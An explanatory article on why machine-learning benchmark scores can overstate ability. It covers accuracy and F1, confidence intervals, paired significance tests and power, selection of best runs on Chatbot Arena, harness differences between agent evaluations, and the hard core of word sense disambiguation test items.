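# How benchmark scores can overstate what a model can do, and how to check a reported gain

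## What a benchmark score is and what it is taken to show

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The practice took its present form in the late 1980s. After years of large promises about translation and object recognition, DARPA, the US defence research agency, began to fund work on concrete problems with public data and a common test on unseen material, as Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. Benchmarks are now the field's main way of ranking its methods, and the results also reach people outside it. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that chief executives have cited their company's score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, to shareholders.

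People read benchmark scores as measures of ability, and often they are, roughly. But a score can also rise through luck, a faulty answer key, leaked questions or long practice on the same test. Checking a reported gain means working out how much of it comes from these causes.

### Items, gold labels and scores

An item is one question or task in a test set, such as a picture of a handwritten digit to identify, a product review to mark as praise or complaint, or a software bug to repair. Each item has a gold label, the answer that counts as correct, which human annotators usually supply. Accuracy is the share of items on which a system's answer matches the gold label, so strictly speaking it measures agreement with the annotators.

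Accuracy can hide differences between systems when some answers are much more common than others. Suppose a clinic wants to sort eight routine messages and two urgent ones. System 1 marks everything routine. System 2 gets seven of the routine messages and one of the urgent ones right. Both have 80% accuracy, but computing an F1 score for each class distinguishes them. Precision (P) is the share of items a system put in a class that belong there, and recall (R) is the share of items belonging there that it found. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both P and R are high.

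| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1, routine messages | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| F1, urgent messages | 0 | 0.50 |
| Micro-averaged F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Macro-averaged F1 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

The macro average is the mean of the class scores, so the two urgent messages count as much as the eight routine ones. The micro average pools the hits and errors of all classes before computing the score, so every item counts equally. When each item has exactly one label, micro F1 equals accuracy, as *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) shows. Micro F1 and accuracy can differ when an item has several labels, and *How is a data-driven approach better than random choice* (2016) gives the formulas for that case.

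System 1 is also a baseline, a simple method whose score other scores are compared with. It reaches 80% while ignoring what the messages contain. The University of Edinburgh's course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* advise running the simplest possible method first, then a stronger one such as the best published system. Researchers have sometimes neglected this advice. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 survey papers on evaluation, gives an example from recommender systems, where an older technique called matrix factorization beat all the newer methods in the comparison once it was properly tuned.

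### Training, development and test data

Developers fit a system on training data and compare versions of it, with different sizes or settings, on development data (also called validation data). They should keep the test data for one final measurement.

The first reason for the split is overfitting. A flexible enough system can match the quirks of its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. The Edinburgh notes illustrate this with polynomial curves fitted to scattered points. A higher degree lets the curve bend more often, and the error on the training points keeps falling as the degree rises. The error on held-out points is lowest at the fifth degree, and by the ninth the curve plainly follows the noise.

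A developer can overfit to a test set without training on it. The University of Cambridge's handout *Dataset splitting* gives an example with 100 test items, on which an existing method, A, scores 68% and a researcher's new method, B, scores 64%. The researcher changes a setting and gets 62%, then keeps trying and reaches 77% after eight experiments. If both methods reliably get 40% of all items right and have a 50% chance on each of the rest, both have a true accuracy of 70%, and changing B's settings only changes which of its guesses are right. Under those conditions, a single run scores 77% or more about one time in twenty, but the best of eight independent runs does so about one time in three. The gain would probably disappear on 100 new items.

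Kaggle, a platform for prediction contests, uses one test set for its public leaderboard and another for the final ranking. The Edinburgh notes describe a competitor who understood the danger of overfitting to the public test set but still climbed to second place on that leaderboard through small revisions, then finished below one of the available baselines in the final ranking. When a whole field chooses its systems on one test set year after year, researchers call this adaptive overfitting. How much it inflates scores in practice has to be measured.

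### What "human level" means on a leaderboard

Many leaderboards include a row for human performance, and people soon call a system that scores higher superhuman. Since the gold labels come from people, there is usually no independent truth to score people against. Benchmark makers mostly report how well some annotators agree with others as human performance.

Benchmark makers have measured human performance in quite different ways. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined two language benchmarks that were prominent at the time. For the first version of SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia, the makers took one worker's answer as the human prediction and scored it against the other workers' answers. For the second version, they used the majority answer of about five workers. A majority vote cancels individual mistakes,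 which tends to raise the human score, while scoring one worker against the others probably lowers it. For six of the ten language tasks in SuperGLUE, the human score came from only 100 test items each, while the systems answered the full sets. Disclosed pay for annotators ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour.

By these figures, the best systems at the time had outperformed people on six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks. Declerck and colleagues concluded that the comparison could not support a claim that the systems had superhuman ability or a claim that they lacked it.

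Agreement between annotators is also a rough ceiling on scores, as *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* (2021) notes, because the gold label is partly arbitrary where annotators disagree. A model can still exceed that ceiling by exploiting clues to how the annotators settled the ambiguous items. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) nevertheless offers a way to use imperfect annotations to bound the probability that a model is more accurate than the average annotator. By that method, some classifiers of sentiment and of logical inference between sentences were already more accurate than the average annotator.

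### From a two-point lead to "more able"

Suppose system A answers 800 of 1,000 items correctly and system B answers 820. Readers would naturally conclude that B is more able, for example at reasoning or understanding text. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the crudest form of this habit, which is to treat a good result on a mathematics benchmark as proof of general mathematical ability.

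Freiesleben and Zezulka write the step as M ∧ A → I, where a measurement and some assumptions together yield an inference. Without the assumptions, we can conclude only that model B matched 20 more gold labels than model A on these items, on this occasion.

They divide the inference from score to ability into three stages. The first, which they call generalization, goes from the items in the test to other items of the same kind. If ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, the observed error of a system f on n items is (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), and the aim is to estimate the expected error E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] over the whole population of such items. The observed error is a sound estimate of the expected error if the test items are independent of the system, are drawn at random from that population, and are numerous enough. The second stage, extrapolation, goes from this benchmark to other benchmarks for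 the same task. The third, conceptualization, goes from benchmarks to the task itself. It relies more on argument and less on data than the earlier stages, since one has to judge whether the items cover the task and whether the scoring rule rewards what counts as success in it.

For the everyday claim about A and B, the assumptions come down to these:

1. The gap is larger than chance would produce, B is not the luckiest of many unreported attempts, and both systems ran with the same harness (the prompts, tools, time limits and answer-reading code). Small differences in procedure can matter. Liao and colleagues report that unstated choices in computing BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, can shift it by 1.8 points, when 0.14 separated the top two systems on one leaderboard.
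2. The 20 extra items reflect a broad improvement. B may have gained 60 items and lost 40, and the 60 may all be of one peculiar kind.
3. The gold labels are right, above all on the items where A and B differ.
4. B would keep its lead on fresh items that somebody collected in the same way.
5. A system cannot get the items right by a shortcut, a cue that predicts the gold label without the ability in question.
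6. Neither system met the items or their answers, whether in training or during the test.
7. The items, taken together, represent the ability that the claim names.

In *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, Oh (2026) tested whether leads are broad on ten public leaderboards that average over several tasks or data sets. Oh compared every pair of models in the top 20 on each board and checked whether the model with the better mean won on more than 60% of the components, whether its lead exceeded a fifth of the standard deviation of the component-by-component differences, and whether reversing the order would require dropping more than a fifth of the components. In more than half of the pairs, the lead failed at least one of these tests. Failing one test out of three is fairly easy, and the thresholds are conventions. Still, on MMLU the failures were most frequent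 among the top ten models, where people announce new records.

### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability its makers say it measures. Psychologists worked on construct validity long before there were language models. In 1955 Cronbach and Meehl, whom *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes, held that the question comes up whenever a test stands in for an attribute that nobody can measure directly. Reading comprehension is such an attribute, so anyone who offers a set of questions about paragraphs as a measure of it needs to argue that the questions do measure it. In a survey of 445 benchmark papers, a little under half contained no argument for the validity of their benchmark.

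The best-known criticism of benchmarks along these lines is *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021). It argues that no finite data set can represent an open-ended ability such as "language understanding" or "visual understanding", because any data set is specific, limited and tied to the circumstances in which it was made. The title refers to a Sesame Street book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world and finds a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

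Raji and colleagues support this with the history of two well-known benchmarks. The creators of GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, informally asked colleagues for ideas, got 30 proposals, and filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats. They ended up with a handful of English tasks on single sentences and sentence pairs, without a theory of what understanding consists of to justify the selection. ImageNet's creators spoke of mapping the entire world of objects, but 45% of its images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Claims about what benchmarks show grew despite these limits. In 2021, when Microsoft's model passed the human score on SuperGLUE, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues argue that a larger benchmark would not solve the problem.

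An opinion poll is also finite, but a thousand voters can represent millions because the pollster knows what the population is and can draw from it at random. Nobody has a list of all the acts that make up understanding a language, so GLUE cannot be a random sample of them. The statistical guarantee therefore covers only more items like those in GLUE.

A narrow test may still track a broad ability if the systems that do well on it also do well elsewhere. To examine this, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. A knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark ranked the models about as similarly as two benchmarks of the same kind did, so a higher score on a "reasoning" benchmark is hard to tell apart from a gain in knowledge. When models were ranked by accuracy, BBQ, a benchmark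 for social bias, agreed more with the reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. One BBQ item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text does not settle it, and a model can miss that through prejudice or bad reasoning. In one version of the analysis, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept.

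Ability tests may overlap simply because the abilities of current models rise together. Desai and colleagues did not separate out a general factor of this kind. If it exists, it gives some support for reading a single score broadly, but that support would depend on how current models are built.

Raji and colleagues still recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks, such as the speech recognition and translation problems for which DARPA adopted the format. For example, a hospital choosing software to transcribe its doctors' dictation can record a few hundred dictations, have them typed up carefully, and pick the system with the fewest errors, all without a theory of language understanding.

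Model rankings can carry over to a new data set even when the scores do not. Researchers built a data set called ImageNot from noisy web images, matching ImageNet in size but otherwise making it as different as they could. They then trained the main image-recognition designs of the period on it from scratch. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures, however, do not carry over even between similar data sets. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore think ImageNet supports claims about which model is better far more firmly than claims about how often a model will be right.

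This defence is weaker for language models. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) points out that rankings are stable only when all the models learned from the same data. Developers of language models train on different, mostly undisclosed collections of text, so one model may have had more practice on material like the test. The paper proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before comparing them, but few leaderboards do this. Rankings based on averages over many tasks can also be unstable, since adding a few weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order of the top models.

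## Is the gain larger than chance, selection and test conditions would produce?

When a system gains a point or two, it makes sense to rule out luck, selection and unequal test conditions before studying what kind of items produced the gain. Much of this work is arithmetic. For example, on a test of 630 items, each marked right or wrong, System A might answer 504 correctly, or 80%.

### The margin of error of one score

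Imagine that the 630 items came at random from a large population of similar items. Another draw would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error (SE) is the typical size of that variation:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For an accuracy p on n items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). A score of 80% on 630 items therefore has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/630), or 1.6 points. The 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here runs from 76.9% to 83.1%. If the whole exercise were repeated many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true accuracy. One point on this test is about 6 items, so the margin of 3 points is about 20 items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error and the number of items next to every score. When items can earn partial credit, the standard error is the standard deviation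 of the item scores divided by √n.

The interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor when there are few draws. If a system answers all of 20 items correctly, p(1 − p) is zero and the formula gives a margin of error of zero, even though 20 items can't establish that the true accuracy is exactly 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, simulated test results from randomly drawn true accuracies and counted how often the interval contained the true value. With 100 items, intervals labelled 95% contained it only 92.5% of the time.

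They recommend two replacements: the Wilson interval, a standard formula that stays sensible near 0% and 100%, and a Bayesian interval, which runs from the 2.5% point to the 97.5% point of a Beta(1 + number right, 1 + number wrong) distribution. For 20 right out of 20, both put the lower limit at about 84%. The choice of interval hardly matters on the 630-item test, where the Wilson interval runs from 76.7% to 82.9%.

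F1 is not an average over items, so its interval needs a different method. For a single class, Bowyer and colleagues count the true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives, add 1 to each count, and use the results as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. They draw a few thousand sets of proportions from that distribution and compute F1 for each set. The middle 95% of those F1 values is the interval.

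All this assumes that the items are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related items. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error. A rule from survey sampling explains the increase. If items come in groups of m and results within a group have correlation ρ, then n items carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones.

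Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated by varying the names and numbers in templates. Scores on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from only 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the target score about half the time. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so by the rule above those 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones.

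The effect is much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from 12 code repositories, where 40 tasks from two repositories gave as much information as about 26 tasks picked at random. Qiu suggests estimating ρ from the published results of earlier systems, because it is hard to tell how much sources differ from a test that draws on very few of them.

### Comparing two systems item by item

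Suppose system B answers 510 items correctly, or 81.0%. If we know only the two totals, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is 2.2 points. The margin of error is 4.4 points either way, so chance could easily produce a one-point lead.

We can do much better with the individual answers. Items that both systems get right, or both get wrong, carry no information about which is better. Let b be the number of items that only B gets right and c the number that only A gets right. If the systems are equally good, each of these disagreements is like the toss of a fair coin, and the p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. When b is the larger number,

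p = 2 × P(X ≥ b), where X follows a Binomial(b + c, ½) distribution.

This is the exact form of McNemar's test, doubled to cover a lead in either direction. By convention, researchers count a difference as significant when p is below 0.05. The gain itself is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. A leaderboard would show the following two cases identically, as 80.0% against 81.0%:

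| | B fixes 6 items, breaks none | B fixes 30 items, breaks 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Net gain | 6 items | 6 items |
| Disagreements | 6 | 54 |
| Standard error of the gain | 0.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Exact p | 0.03 | 0.50 |

The smallest result that can pass is six to none, since five to none gives p = 0.06. A net gain of fewer than six items is never significant by this test, however large the benchmark. With 54 disagreements, B would have to win 35 to 19, a net gain of 16 items. A significant result still needs other checks, because a developer could also get six to none by tuning a system to a handful of known inputs.

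Published reports rarely include item-level answers. Miller asks authors to publish at least the correlation r between the two systems' item scores, which lets readers calculate the paired standard error as √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B). The same items are usually hard for both systems, so r is positive and the paired error is smaller than the unpaired one. If the two standard errors are equal and r is 0.5, pairing halves the variance without adding test items.

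### Whether the test could have detected the gain

The power of a comparison is the probability that it turns out significant when a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Miller gives a formula for the smallest difference that a test can detect with a chosen power:

δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) × √((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/n)

The first factor is 2.8 for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The term ω² measures how much the true difference between the systems varies from item to item, σ² is the random variation in a system's answers to the same item, and K is the number of answers collected per item. With one right-or-wrong answer per item, the expression in the inner brackets is roughly the share of items that only one system answers correctly. In the table's second column that share is 54/630, or 8.6%, so the smallest detectable gain is a little over 3 points,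 or about 20 items. Detecting a one-point gain with the same share would take about 6,700 items. A non-significant result on 630 items is therefore weak evidence that two systems are equally good.

Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on a calculation in which 969 are enough to detect a 3-point difference. That calculation assumes no random variation in the model's answers, which is possible on some multiple-choice tests if the score is the probability the model assigns to the right option. With the variation he assumes elsewhere for single sampled answers, the same formula gives about 3,900 questions. Sampling more answers per question makes smaller differences detectable, but it can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of questions. On a test of 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest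 detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Many claimed improvements in natural-language processing were probably too small to detect reliably with the test sets used. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) estimated that on SST-2, a GLUE sentiment task with 1,821 test items, a new system needed a lead of about 1.0 point over the best existing one for the comparison to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real lead of that size. Claimed improvements averaged 0.6 points. On MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same, the required lead was 1.6 points and the average claimed improvement was 0.6. Across tasks, the paper predicted adequate power for only 46% of the comparisons it collected. Card and colleagues based these estimates on typical rates of agreement between systems, because most of the papers reported no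 significance test and their item-level answers were not available to them. Claimed gains on the larger GLUE tasks were more often big enough to detect. On MNLI, with nearly 10,000 items, the average claimed gain was about 1 point and the detectable minimum was 0.7.

Low power also inflates the gains that reach statistical significance. Suppose B's true advantage on the 630-item test is one point and the systems disagree on 54 items. B needs a net gain of at least 16 items, or 2.5 points, for the result to be significant, so every significant result in B's favour is at least two and a half times the true advantage. If researchers publish mainly their significant results, many published gains will be exaggerated.

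Card and colleagues recommend simulation for scores without a convenient formula for power. The researcher assumes a true difference and a rate of agreement, generates thousands of artificial test results from them, and runs the planned test on each. The power is the share of results that are significant in the right direction. Using this method, they estimated that a typical translation test of 2,000 sentences has about a 75% chance of detecting a difference of 1 BLEU point.

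### New splits and repeated runs

Even a very small p-value is calculated from one particular split of the data into training and test sets. *We need to talk about standard splits* (Gorman and Bedrick, 2019) tested how much this matters for part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For years, researchers had trained taggers on the same sections of a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles and tested them on the same later sections. Gorman and Bedrick chose nine taggers from 2000 to 2018, each reported by its makers to be the best on this standard split when it came out, and got six of them to run. On the standard split, the six ranked in the same order as published, and every difference was statistically significant.

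Gorman and Bedrick then divided the articles' sentences at random 20 times, retraining and retesting the taggers each time. Most of the ranking held, but the Stanford tagger's lead over an older tagger, LAPOS, did not. Stanford had scored 97.35% on the standard split, against 97.22% for LAPOS. On the 20 random splits, it was significantly better only once and scored lower twice. On a re-annotated version of much of the same text, it was never significantly better and scored lower in 14 of the 20 splits. The number of significant wins depends partly on the strict threshold set by a Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, but the number of splits on which Stanford scored lower does not.

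Gorman and Bedrick concluded that the Stanford tagger's lead was overfitted to the standard split. Clustering may also have contributed, because McNemar's test treated some 130,000 words as independent although words from the same article resemble one another. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) replied in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* that random splits also overstate performance, because the test sentences still come from the same collection as the training sentences. In their experiments, even splits designed to be as hard as possible often underestimated the error on newly collected text.

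A language model's score usually changes when the same model is run again. This variation can be measured even for large commercial models, which nobody can retrain 20 times to compare splits. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps using tools. They ran 12 combinations of model, harness and settings ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word, did not help. Even at zero, rounding and the way servers batch requests cause small differences. Two runs often diverge within the first few percent of the text and then follow different strategies.

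One of these agents solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The ordinary standard error for that score on 500 tasks is 2.1 points. Since variances add, about half of the variance came from the run and half from the choice of tasks. Repeated runs reduce only the half that came from the run. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which summarizes the power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36.

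Large differences between agents generally hold up when a test is rerun. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up existing programs, reports three runs of each of eight agents. The leading agent's score ranged from 32.7% to 40.2%, but it came first every time, and only close neighbours in the ranking swapped places. Some benchmarks now require repeated trials. *DeltaSelect* (2026) notes that the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, requires at least five per task.

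### The best of many attempts

A team that tests several equally good variants and reports the highest score, as in the Cambridge example with its eight experiments, is selecting for luck. If the variants' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of ten scores will average 1.54 standard errors above the true level. The figure is 0.56 for two variants, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. On a 630-item test with a standard error of 1.6 points, the best of ten would show a gain of about 2.5 points from chance alone.

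That figure applies when each variant is tested on its own fresh items. When all ten are tested on the same items, they share some luck, because an easy set raises every score. This shared luck cancels when we compare them. If each pair of variants disagrees on 54 of the 630 items, the remaining luck in each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and the winner's expected excess is about 1.3 points, or 8 items, which is still more than many published gains.

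A Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of attempts. With ten variants, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.005, and a system that fixes six items and breaks none no longer passes; it would have to fix nine and break none. The correction is stricter than necessary when the variants are very similar. A simpler remedy is to test the winner once more on items not used to choose it. Either way, one has to know the number of attempts, which published results seldom include.

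The best-documented dispute over selection concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena's operators use a statistical method called Bradley-Terry to turn the votes into ratings. The difference between two models' ratings gives how often one is expected to beat the other. On Arena's scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes.

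Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that some companies had privately tested many unnamed variants and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

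It is less clear how much this raised ratings. Singh and colleagues put the simulated benefit of testing ten variants at about 100 points in their summary of findings, but at about 50 points for twenty variants in the body of the paper. In a small experiment they ran on the site, two identical copies of one model received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different candidate versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

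Arena disputed much of this in a published response. It objected that the spread of the simulated ratings was arbitrary. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said the effect shrinks as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the two identical copies' margins of error overlap. It added that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any company could use it if there was capacity. Still, it announced that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's rating as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived.

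Luck alone could plausibly produce Arena's lower figure. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-rated of 50 equally good models would score about 14 points too high. In the simulation by Singh and colleagues, the variants also differed in true quality, so part of the winner's lead was real and would remain after fresh votes removed the effect of luck. A company that enters 27 candidates and keeps the one voters like best therefore has a lasting advantage over a company that enters one, though it has selected for appeal to Arena's visitors.

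Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all prompts users typed into the site. In a training experiment, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% lifted a model's win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that this result does not carry over directly to ratings based on human votes, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model.

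### The same benchmark under different conditions

In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released new models, each with a table of benchmark scores. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the tables and found that they disagreed about older models whose abilities could not have changed:

| | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
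| Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench | 19.6% | 46.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | 68.3% |

Marie attributes gaps of this size to differences in the benchmark version, harness, tools, budgets or scoring, and the companies did not publish enough to tell which. Anthropic's and Meta's tables both put Opus 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench. But a reader who took Opus 5's score from Anthropic's table and GPT-5.6 Sol's from Meta's would conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead by 20 points.

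Companies do mix sources this way. Google, for example, copied the 75.4% for Opus 5 from Anthropic's announcement. Reusing a published score is fine if the conditions match, as Marie says. But a company may run its own new model in the newest harness at the highest reasoning effort (the setting for how long a model works on a problem before answering), while listing older or lower-effort scores for its rivals.

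The number of attempts can matter even more. If a system makes m attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from m. Averaged over all tasks, this gives the pass@k score. The agent that solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt solved 52.9% when Bjarnason and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of five attempts worked. It succeeded on all five attempts for only 15.5%. Each of these figures could appear in a table as the agent's score.

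Other settings also have large effects. In the same study, reducing the temperature from 1 to 0 lowered one agent's score by 11 points, and changes in prompt wording alone have moved word sense disambiguation scores by about five points. Reported harness effects are often larger. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). *Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6's results on Terminal-Bench varied by 20 points or more between harnesses.

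Most such comparisons use a single run in each harness, so some of the difference is random variation between runs. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) gives an extreme case from a simulated shop with only 15 tasks. Changing the agent's strategy lowered one model's score by four tasks, from 0.67 to 0.40. But rerunning another model without any changes raised its score by two tasks, from 0.73 to 0.87.

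*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares the effect of switching coding harnesses with that of rerunning the same harness unchanged. It tested seven models in three widely used harnesses. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same one. No harness was best for all models. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points for eight of the twelve pairings they examined.

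Some of the exceptions were large. One model scored 8 to 9 points lower in the harness OpenCode than in the other two, apparently because OpenCode did not resume answers that had hit a length limit. Another scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in one of the others, averaged over two runs on the 45 hard tasks. Liu and Han calculate that with so few tasks, a true difference of a dozen points would be statistically significant only about half the time. With 445 tasks, a true difference of about 5 points would be significant four times in five.

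The choice of harness can also change which model looks best, more on some benchmarks than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how well the rankings from different harnesses agree. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a web-browsing test, although the second figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from near 0 to 0.58.

The right comparison depends on the claim. Someone choosing a coding product should test each product as sold, including its harness. Showing that one model is more capable than another requires running both in the same harness, preferably in several, with equal effort, budgets and numbers of attempts, and repeating the runs to see how much the scores vary between identical runs. Anyone comparing two published scores should at least check that the benchmark version, the harness and these settings match. If the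 reports omit these details, a gap of a few points cannot support a conclusion about the models.

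## Which items produced the gain: the hard core of a test set

When a benchmark is new, systems fail on items of every kind, and a better system tends to improve on many kinds at once. After some years, the leading systems all handle the common kinds, so further gains have to come from the few items that remain. These often have rare words, unusual phrasing or wrong labels. A change that helps with these items can raise the score even if the system does no better, or does worse, on everything else.

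Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put the first half of this into a formula. An item of difficulty θ separates systems of ability c to the degree

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where φ peaks when difficulty and ability match, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far developers or their models already know the item. As c rises, the easy items stop separating anyone, and the useful signal moves into the hard ones. Items far beyond every system also contribute nothing, since everyone fails them. Esposito and Zhang assume this shape and do not estimate it from data, but it fits what people see on ageing leaderboards.

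A developer can easily tune a system to the hard remainder because the test has only a few examples of each kind. Suppose a test of word meanings has four sentences in which *tie* means a relationship, and a system misses all four because it picks the sense "drawn match". A developer who biases the system toward the relationship sense gains four items. If the test has no sports reports, the change doesn't lower the benchmark score, and the new errors appear only when someone runs the system on sports reports.

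The word "nibbling" comes from Maru, Conia and colleagues (2022), who use it in *Nibbling at the Hard Core of Word Sense Disambiguation* to describe a system that starts to get some of the hardest items right. They measured which items the best systems of the time missed, and what was lost in getting some of them right. They also warn of "collective hill-climbing" on stale test sets, another name for adaptive overfitting, but they do not measure it.

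### The items that every system missed

Word sense disambiguation is the task of choosing the meaning of a word in its context. *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?* (Navigli, 2026) gives the example of *shot*, which means different things in a flu shot, a shot at the basket and a shot of whisky. The possible meanings usually come from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that lists the most frequent sense of each word first. Most systems learn from SemCor, a collection of texts in which annotators marked the WordNet sense of each word.

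For decades, systems struggled to reach 70%. Neural networks then passed 80%, a figure researchers often quoted as human performance because it was the highest recorded agreement between annotators. But they still made mistakes that no reader would make. In a sentence about banks "battling against a strong wind in the USA", ESCHER, the best system in the study, took *wind* to mean moving air.

Maru and colleagues compared seven systems. Six are neural networks built on pretrained language models, and they use WordNet in different ways. BEM converts the sentence and each dictionary definition into lists of numbers and picks the closest definition. ESCHER takes the sentence and all the candidate definitions as input together and marks the one that fits. Generationary learned to write definitions from other dictionaries as well as WordNet. The other three neural systems are ARES, EWISER and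 GlossBERT. The seventh system, SyntagRank, uses no labelled examples and works from a network of related words.

The test set combines five older ones and has 7,253 items. In 1,301 of them, the word has only one sense in WordNet, so every system gets them right. The seven systems scored between 71.7% (SyntagRank) and 80.7% (ESCHER), and all seven missed the same 541 items, or 7.5% of the test. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of items missed by all seven would be less than one. The errors therefore have common causes, which Maru and colleagues looked for in both the systems and the labels.

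The systems preferred common meanings. On the 541 items, every system chose WordNet's first sense at least 62.7% of the time, and SyntagRank chose it 80.2% of the time, though it was right for only 2.0% of these items. The systems also favored senses seen in training. At least 95% of their answers were senses that occur in SemCor, compared with 67.1% of the correct answers. So only about a third of the hard core required a sense that does not occur in SemCor.

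The contrast between 62.7% and 2.0% makes the bias look bigger than it is, because Maru and colleagues selected items that all seven systems got wrong. When the first sense is correct, at least one of seven systems that favour it will nearly always get the item right, which keeps it out of the hard core. On the full test set, the excess was much smaller: the systems chose the first sense for 69% to 81% of items, and it was correct for 65%.

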